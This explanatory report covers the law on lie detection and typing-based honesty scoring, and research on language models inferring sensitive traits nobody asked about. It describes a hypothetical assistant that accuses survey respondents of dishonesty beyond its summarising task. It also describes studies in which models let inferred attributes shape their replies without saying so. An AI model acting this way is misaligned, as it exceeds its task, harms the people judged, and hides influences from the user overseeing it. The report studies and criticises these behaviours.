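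An employer can't rely on the safety exception to prevent theft, because the Commission limits it to protecting life and health and expressly excludes protecting property against theft or fraud. A bank that watches how loan applicants type has more freedom, because they are customers, not employees. It must still comply with data protection law and the Act's rules on harmful manipulation.

The Act classes emotion recognition outside the banned settings as high-risk. Companies that supply such systems will have to manage risks, test accuracy and provide for human oversight. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a July amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027. The delay does not affect the workplace ban or the general duty, in force since August 2026, to tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition.

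The Act allows police and border authorities to use lie detectors, but it classes "polygraphs or similar tools" as high-risk systems when used for law enforcement or for migration, asylum and border control. A system that timed travellers' typed answers for a border agency would probably also count as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the July amendment, gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to bring older high-risk systems into line. The asylum seeker therefore gets weaker protection than the job applicant, although a wrong verdict could do the asylum seeker far more harm.

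Article 5(1)(d) also bans AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Police could still use a system to support an assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts. Labelling someone a likely thief from a typing score alone would not meet that condition.

### American lie-detector laws

The United States has no general equivalent to the AI Act's ban, but it has restricted lie detection at work for much longer. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting that an employee or applicant take a lie-detector test. Government employers are exempt.

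The law covers polygraphs, voice stress analysers and any similar device used to give "a diagnostic opinion regarding the honesty or dishonesty" of a person. Software that scores hesitation could fit this description because, like a voice stress analyser, it measures how someone responds rather than whether the answer is plausible. The method in Valacich and Jenkins's patent also resembles a polygraph test.

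The Labor Department's regulations under the Employee Polygraph Protection Act exclude written honesty tests, "machine-scored or otherwise", from the definition of a lie detector. An employer could argue that the timing software is a new way of scoring a written test. An applicant could answer that the exclusion covers what people write, and that scoring involuntary pauses turns the questionnaire into the kind of device Congress wanted to keep out of hiring. The text supports both positions, and neither the Act nor the regulations mention typing.

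If the applicant's interpretation is right, an employer could have less freedom to use the timing software than to use a polygraph. The Act allows private employers some polygraph tests, for example when they reasonably suspect an employee of involvement in a theft, but those exceptions apply only to polygraphs.

Massachusetts extends its ban on lie-detector tests to written tests. Its statute defines a lie-detector test to include any device or "written examination" used to help detect deception or assess honesty. Employers may not give such tests to applicants, and job applications must carry a notice of the ban.

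Brendan Baker relied on this law when he sued the pharmacy chain CVS. He had applied for a job there in 2021 and recorded answers to interview questions through HireVue, a video interviewing company. According to his complaint, software from another company, Affectiva, analysed features such as facial expressions and tone of voice, and the resulting assessment covered integrity. CVS had not given him the required notice about lie detectors.

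In February 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss *Baker v. CVS Health*. The ruling shows that an applicant's claim about AI interviews can proceed under a statute written for older devices. The judge had to assume that Baker's allegations were true, so the ruling did not decide whether HireVue's system was a lie detector. The parties reportedly settled later that year.

### Wiretap suits over web forms

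Other Americans have sued over the recording itself. Florentino Javier asked for an insurance quote on a website run by Assurance IQ. Software from a second company, ActiveProspect, recorded what he did on the page as he filled in the form. He clicked a button indicating agreement to a privacy policy only afterwards. Companies use this software partly to prove that customers have agreed to receive sales calls.

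Javier sued under California's wiretap law, which requires all parties to consent. The trial court ruled against him because he had agreed to the recording afterward. In May 2022 a federal appeals court reversed that ruling in *Javier v. Assurance IQ*, concluding that consent has to come before the recording. The appeals court's decision was unpublished, so it did not bind later courts, but it encouraged many similar suits.

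These lawsuits have been hard to win. In January 2023 the trial judge found that Javier had apparently sued too late, but let him amend the complaint. The judge also accepted that ActiveProspect could count as an outside listener because it was able to use the data for its own purposes. In April 2025 the same judge ruled against customers in *Torres v. Prudential Financial*, a case about the same software, because they had no evidence that ActiveProspect read or tried to read their messages in transit, which this part of California's law requires.

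A vendor that scored honesty live would be in a weaker position than ActiveProspect, because it would analyse typing as it arrived. But the wiretap law protects the contents of a communication. The deleted words "Only once" are content, while a four-second pause may be only information about how someone communicated. An employer that ran its own script and kept the results could also argue that a party to a conversation can't eavesdrop on it.

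Courts in other states read their wiretap laws differently. The highest court in Massachusetts decided in *Vita v. New England Baptist Hospital* (2024) that the state's law did not clearly cover tracking people as they browse a website. Massachusetts law strongly protects job applicants from lie-detector tests but gives them less protection from recording.

### An employer that scores hesitation

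Suppose the employer turns its one question about theft into an online honesty questionnaire, and a vendor's trained model analyses each applicant's keystrokes and scores their truthfulness for the employer. The table applies the laws to this plan and three alternatives. "Probably" marks an interpretation that no court decision described here has settled.

| What the employer does | European Union | US federal lie-detector law | Massachusetts |
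|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a trained model to infer lying from keystrokes | Probably banned by the AI Act | Unclear | Probably banned |
| Flags every pause over three seconds by a fixed rule | Probably outside the AI Act; data protection law applies | Unclear | Probably banned |
| Scores only the written answers for honesty | Outside the emotion ban; high-risk if an AI system does it | Allowed | Banned |
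| Uses average times to find confusing questions | Allowed with a proper notice and legal ground | Allowed | Allowed |

The second row shows an odd feature of European law, which is that the AI Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. A crude three-second limit could therefore fall outside a ban that applies to a trained model, even if the model made fewer mistakes. The employer would still have to justify the limit under the GDPR, and the limit's error rate would make that harder.

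The two legal systems differ in the third row. European law is strict about inferring a state of mind from someone's typing, but treats an honesty questionnaire scored by AI as a high-risk recruitment tool that an employer may use with safeguards. Massachusetts bans judging a person's honesty, whether the evidence comes from a machine or a written test.

The employer might add a box reading, "I agree that software may analyse my typing to assess my honesty." This is clearer than any notice in the survey experiments, and if it appeared before recording began, it would help the employer defend against a California wiretap claim. But it would not lift the European ban, which has no exception for consent, or help under the American lie-detector laws, which forbid the employer to ask for such consent.

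Disability law adds another constraint. The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts hiring tests that tend to screen out disabled people unless the tests are job-related and necessary, and EU law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation. An applicant with a tremor or a screen reader could ask the employer to ignore response times, but only if the applicant knew that the form recorded them.

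## Language models that infer traits nobody asked about

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can judge someone's honesty while doing an unrelated task, such as answering a chemistry question or summarising a spreadsheet. Nobody has to decide to assess honesty, as an employer does when it scores hesitation. The model can base its judgement on someone's typing only if it receives data about how they typed.

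### What reaches the model

If someone types "Only once" into a chat window, deletes it and sends "No, never", the model normally receives only "No, never". The page may record the deletion, but the model can't use it unless the software passes it on.

Timing is usually missing too. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) found that models by default don't account for the time between messages. In its tests, models had to decide whether to look something up again after a delay, such as a share price that could have changed. Even with the date and time at the start of each message, none scored above 65% on a measure where guessing gives 50%, though newer models may do better.

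A developer can supply typing times in the same way. The test prompts in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) include log entries that mark when a user started and finished typing, and the model reads these entries as ordinary text.

Chatbot companies hold timing data whether or not their models receive it. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real chatbot conversations, includes timestamps for nearly every message in its ChatGPT and Grok conversations. Excluding the slowest 1% of replies, users took an average of 26 minutes to reply to ChatGPT and 16 minutes to reply to Grok. People must spend much of that time doing something else, so the gap between messages would be a poor measure of hesitation even for a model that received it.

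Users can also supply timing themselves, by uploading a file that contains it.

### Estimating expertise from keystrokes

In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) deliberately gave a model typing data so that it could estimate how much a person knows about the subject of their question. Forty students used a chatbot for tasks in chemistry, computer science and business. They typed 1,270 questions and rated their expertise for each on a five-level scale from novice to expert.

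The researchers summarised the keystrokes for each word. Each summary gave the average and standard deviation of the hold times and of four intervals between keys, along with the typing speed and the number of backspace presses. They separately summarised keystrokes made before the first character of the finished question, so the model, GPT-4.1, could receive traces of a beginning the student had abandoned. The model also received ten other questions from the same student, with the student's self-ratings.

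| Basis for the estimate | Average error, in levels |
|---|---|
| Strongest earlier method | 1.16 |
| Always guessing "novice" (calculated from the ratings) | 0.95 |
| Typing alone | 0.79 |
| Text alone | 0.49 |
| Text and typing | 0.40 |

Park and colleagues emphasise that their method's error was 65.7% lower than that of the strongest earlier method. But the earlier method did worse than always guessing "novice" would have, because students gave themselves that rating for about half the questions. Using typing data reduced the error from 0.49 to 0.40, which is equivalent to being one level closer on about one question in eleven.

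The result for typing alone is harder to interpret because that version also had the student's ten other self-ratings. It could have beaten 0.95 by learning each student's usual level, without using the keystrokes.

The format of the data also mattered. Unprocessed key times barely improved on text alone (0.483 against 0.488), while a single summary for the whole question gave most of the benefit (0.410). A raw keystroke log may therefore be of little use to a model.

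Typing data helped when a student's wording was misleading. One student who claimed expertise in computer science asked the chatbot for everything it knew about two scheduling methods. From the text alone, the model rated the student a novice because the request was so broad. With the typing data added, it rated the student an expert, citing steady typing of the technical terms. But in another case, using typing data alone, it rated a chemistry beginner as proficient because the student typed fluently.

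Under its instructions, the model can lower its estimate when a user hesitates over technical terms or corrects them, but it must not raise the estimate because of steady typing alone. This guards against overestimating users, but it also makes a tremor or an unfamiliar keyboard more likely to count against them than in their favour. In one output, the model cited 39 backspace presses on the word "accounting" as a sign that the student was not fluent with the term, but deleting half a sentence to rephrase it could produce a similar count.

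The practical benefit is also uncertain. Sixteen of the students later rated three answers to each of 522 of their questions on a five-point scale. Answers that ignored expertise averaged 3.59, those based on the model's estimate of expertise averaged 3.98, and those based on the student's own rating averaged 4.01. The last two did not differ reliably, so a chatbot could have done as well by asking students how much they knew. It is unclear whether the typing data made anyone more satisfied, because the researchers did not test answers based on text alone.

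Misjudging a user's expertise is relatively harmless, since a user who gets too simple an answer can ask for a fuller one. A developer could also give the model the same keystroke summaries and ask whether the user is being honest, but nothing in this experiment suggests that the model would answer correctly.

### Held inside the model, stated or silently used

Inferring a trait nobody asked about can mean several things. Suppose a student asks a chatbot about molecular symmetry. The numbers inside the model may differ for beginners and experts, whether or not this affects the answer. The model may state its inference, as in "Since you're new to chemistry, start with water." Or it may give an easier explanation without saying why.

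The evidence that models represent such traits internally is mostly indirect. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, used a small program to convert more than a million Reddit comments into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and trained simple classifiers to predict the writers' traits from them. The classifiers' F1 scores exceeded those from always guessing the most common group by 0.25 for gender, 0.24 for being under 25, and 0.20 to 0.23 for four personality traits.

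These gains are smaller than they look. If a group is evenly split, guessing by coin toss would already gain about 0.17 on this measure. Agarwalla and Sayer also focused on the combinations of forum and trait that had looked most promising in earlier rounds, and some comments stated the writer's gender outright. The study used an embedding model, not a chatbot, so it shows only that ordinary text carries some information about its writer.

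*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) cites more direct work, in which models formed internal hypotheses about users and, as a result, treated people with the same goal differently. The paper's own study examined the traits a model states when software instructs it to look for them. An app called Priva-See collected ten photos from each of 465 people's phones, along with their contacts, calendar and current location. Language models then wrote five inferences about each person, who rated them.

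| Person's rating | Share of inferences |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 48.8% |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7% |
| Neither | 3.6% |
| Somewhat inaccurate | 13.1% |
| Extremely inaccurate | 17.8% |

Some inferences were personal, such as a diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and the name of the medication. Almost a quarter were easier to get right because they were about "you or someone close to you", which covers many people. Priva-See selected the inferences most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate, so the ratings don't describe all the inferences the models made.

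A third of the errors were wrong assumptions about income, often because a person lived in a richer or poorer area than their earnings would suggest. About 12% came from applying a correct observation to the wrong person. For example, one person was said to have a personal connection to a horse, based on photos of their daughter. An analyst who attributes a pause to dishonesty can make the same type of mistake.

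Priva-See's instructions asked the models for sensitive traits, although the phone owners had asked no question. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had no such instruction. The researchers gave each model a fictional user's stored records and asked it to handle a routine message, such as one about a hotel booking. Three of the records pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy or financial distress. The researchers analysed only tasks that the assistant could complete without considering the attribute.

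An assistant might ask a hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. The hotel can infer that the guest has diabetes, even though the assistant never mentioned it. To measure this, Huang and colleagues gave each reply to another language model, which made three guesses about the user. They corrected for lucky guesses by subtracting the rate of correct guesses for replies written without the sensitive records.

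| Model | Attribute named, ordinary instructions | Attribute inferable, ordinary instructions | Attribute named, privacy instructions | Attribute inferable, privacy instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
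| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

The first column shows that models state sensitive attributes that nobody asked about, and the third shows that privacy instructions largely stop this. The last column shows that the attributes still shaped the replies. The models completed their tasks almost as often under the privacy instructions.

The percentages are higher than they would be for a single reply, because Huang and colleagues wrote five replies for each case and counted the case if any of them revealed the attribute. Some users would welcome the refrigerator, but the assistant could have asked whether the room had one without mentioning medical supplies.

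In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in assistants that condense a person's history into a hidden profile. If an assistant keeps choosing vegetarian restaurants when nobody has specified a diet, an outsider can guess what the profile contains. Li and colleagues recovered information this way from three commercial memory services and a personal assistant, without access to the stored profiles. Much of the information was still recoverable after the assistants' replies were filtered, and stricter controls made the assistants less useful.

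These systems used text, photos and stored records, and none used timing, so their error rates can't be applied to inferences from pauses or deletions. They do show that a model not mentioning a trait is poor evidence that the trait didn't influence its answer.

### Which inferences people foresee and accept

People are bad at predicting what a model could infer from their words. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short texts, each chosen because it revealed one of eight attributes, such as age, income or place of birth. Participants did only slightly better than chance at identifying which one. When they were told the answer and asked to rewrite the text to hide it, they succeeded in 28% of cases. Most paraphrased, which was the least effective method. Making the text more general or ambiguous worked better.

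A trait that shows in how people type is likely to be harder to hide than one that shows in what they write. People can reread a message before sending it, but most never see a record of how long they held each key or which words they deleted.

In one study, nearly half of the participants were concerned once they knew what a model could infer. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, asked 18 regular ChatGPT users to judge 215 inferences drawn from their own conversations. These users reacted more calmly and were more often curious than distressed, though most found at least one inference uncomfortable because it misrepresented them or because they didn't want the system to know or use it. They were generally comfortable with the chatbot company making inferences, but much less so with advertisers or outside apps using them.

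A sample of 18 people who agreed to share their chat histories is unlikely to be representative, but the much larger Priva-See study also found that inaccurate inferences bothered people. Participants were comfortable with 66% of accurate inferences and 27% of extremely inaccurate ones. When an accurate inference made someone uncomfortable, it was usually because the subject was private. Afterwards, participants were less willing to give apps access to their data, and 52% said they would change how they granted permissions. Radway and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have exaggerated their concern to please the researchers.

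These studies asked about traits such as income, health and occupation. Participants would probably react more strongly to a false judgement of dishonesty, because it would also be insulting, but they weren't asked to rate one.

Language models that read transcripts can also judge people who agreed only to be recorded. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026) describes Thorsten-4, which businesses can use to build psychological profiles from interviews, emails and calls, including calls that a customer may have let a company record only for quality assurance.

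### The belief that slow answers are insincere

Language models learn from human writing, and people commonly treat a pause as a sign of insincerity. *Slow Lies* (Ziano and Wang, 2020) examined this belief in 14 experiments with 7,565 people. In one, participants heard someone deny stealing money or say they had liked a friend's cake. Every version used the same recording, with up to ten seconds of silence inserted before the answer.

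A one-second pause did not reliably change the average sincerity rating. A two-second pause lowered it by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and a five-second pause lowered it by 0.8. A ten-second pause had about the same effect as a five-second pause.

In another experiment, participants watched an actor in a police interrogation answer, "No, I didn't!" They judged the suspect guilty 40% of the time when the answer came immediately and 73% when it came after about five seconds. The actors were neither lying nor telling the truth, so the experiment shows how strongly people believe that a slow answer signals a lie, but not whether they are correct. The average delay for lies in the pooled laboratory studies was about a tenth of a second, far too short for these participants to have noticed.

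Ziano and Wang found that delay hurt credibility less when the answer was unflattering, or when the question was about the distant past and the person might have been trying to remember. Telling participants to ignore the delay removed only about half of the effect, according to Inverse's *time is money*. In Neuroscience News' *Answer Quickly to Be Believed*, Ziano warns that distrusting slow answers would be unfair to a suspect who was merely distracted or thoughtful.

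People seem more likely to see a slow answer as authentic when it is their own. In *Self-other differences in the perceived authenticity of attitudes expressed toward social groups*, Mata and Vaz (2024) had 216 people rate ten social groups, first as fast as possible and then with unlimited time. The participants considered their slower answers a truer expression of their attitudes. When the researchers attributed the same answers to other people, the participants saw no reliable difference.

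The belief is even less suited to texts and emails. *The elementary forms of digital communication* describes the meaning of a delay in these messages as constantly ambiguous.

A model could easily have absorbed the belief that slow answers are lies, but no study appears to have tested this, or whether models infer lying from timing when nobody asks them to. The nearest evidence concerns wording. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), a Mistral model often accepted deceptive texts as truthful because they seemed honest in tone, emotional or coherent. People associate the same qualities with honesty, so the model may have picked up other popular beliefs about lying.

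A simple experiment could test whether a language model infers dishonesty from slow answers when nobody asks it to. Researchers could give the model a survey file, randomly reassign the response times among the respondents, and ask only for a summary. They could repeat this many times and count how often the model described people with long times as possibly dishonest. Since the times would be random, any link between long times and suspected dishonesty would come from the model's assumptions about slow answers.

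### A survey file with timing columns

Suppose a manager uploads the results of a staff survey and asks an AI assistant for a one-page summary. The survey asked, "Have you ever reported hours you didn't work?" All 200 employees answered no. The survey software automatically added a column to the file showing how many seconds each person took to answer. The assistant summarises the answers and adds, "Twenty-one respondents were probably dishonest about their hours, because they took unusually long to answer."

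The best argument for reporting this is that the manager might want to know. People often hire analysts to notice things they would not have thought to ask about. If the assistant suspects that some answers are unreliable and doesn't say so, the manager may trust the survey too much.

This argument supports reporting a sound finding, but the accusation isn't sound. The file has no record of the hours people actually worked. If timing worked as well here as it did for single answers in the museum experiment, and ten employees had lied, only about two of the 21 would be liars. Even that estimate assumes the assistant could compare each slow answer with dozens of truthful ones from the same person. The exact times would make the accusation look well supported, but they show only that the answers were slow.

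One compromise is to add a warning that slow answers can have innocent causes. This is more accurate, but the manager would still have a list of 21 suspects. Ziano and Wang's participants could not fully disregard a pause even when told to, so a warning may not fully remove the manager's suspicion. The experiments did not test written warnings, though, and a specific one, such as a note that several of the 21 had used a screen reader, might work better than a general one.

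The manager's request is another reason not to make the accusation. The manager asked what employees had answered, and summarizing that doesn't require judging each person's honesty. If the manager had asked whether the data were reliable, the assistant could have used the response times to look for people who answered too fast to have read the questions, which is a much better supported inference.

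The employees have the most to lose, though they have the least say. They agreed to answer a survey, perhaps without knowing that it timed them, and they won't see the summary. If the manager can match rows to names, an employee could come under suspicion without learning why. An employee who found out could show timesheets as evidence about the hours but, like the flagged bank customer, could not document why they paused. In Europe, the employer might also be breaking the law.

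The assistant has several options besides making the accusation or ignoring the times.

| What the assistant could write | How well the file supports it |
|---|---|
| "Twenty-one respondents were probably dishonest." | Not supported |
| "Twenty-one respondents may have been dishonest, but there are other explanations." | Possible, but equally true of anyone in the survey |
| "Respondents took longer over the question about hours than over similar questions, so its wording may need checking." | Supported, if the times show it |
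| "The file includes response times, which I have not used to judge individual answers." | Supported, if the assistant has in fact not used them |

The third option gives the manager the useful part of the finding without singling anyone out. In the fourth, the assistant tells the manager that the data exist and lets the manager decide whether there is a good reason to analyse them. Either is better than the accusation, with or without a caveat. If the manager then asks directly who was lying, the assistant should explain that the times can't show this and that payroll or access records would be better evidence.

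Even if an assistant leaves an accusation of dishonesty out of its summary, the inference behind it may still affect what the summary says. In the InferPriv experiment, three of the models almost never named sensitive attributes when instructed to protect privacy, but the attributes still influenced their replies. An assistant told not to call anyone dishonest might likewise give less weight to comments from the 21 slow respondents, or leave those comments out of its list of typical views. Because the manager would see no accusation to question, they would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

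The manager can avoid this by deleting the timing column before uploading the file, since the summary doesn't need it. To find out whether the times affected the summary, the manager could request several summaries with the column and several without it, and compare how they treat the same employees' comments. One of each would not be enough, because a model can word two summaries of the same file differently.
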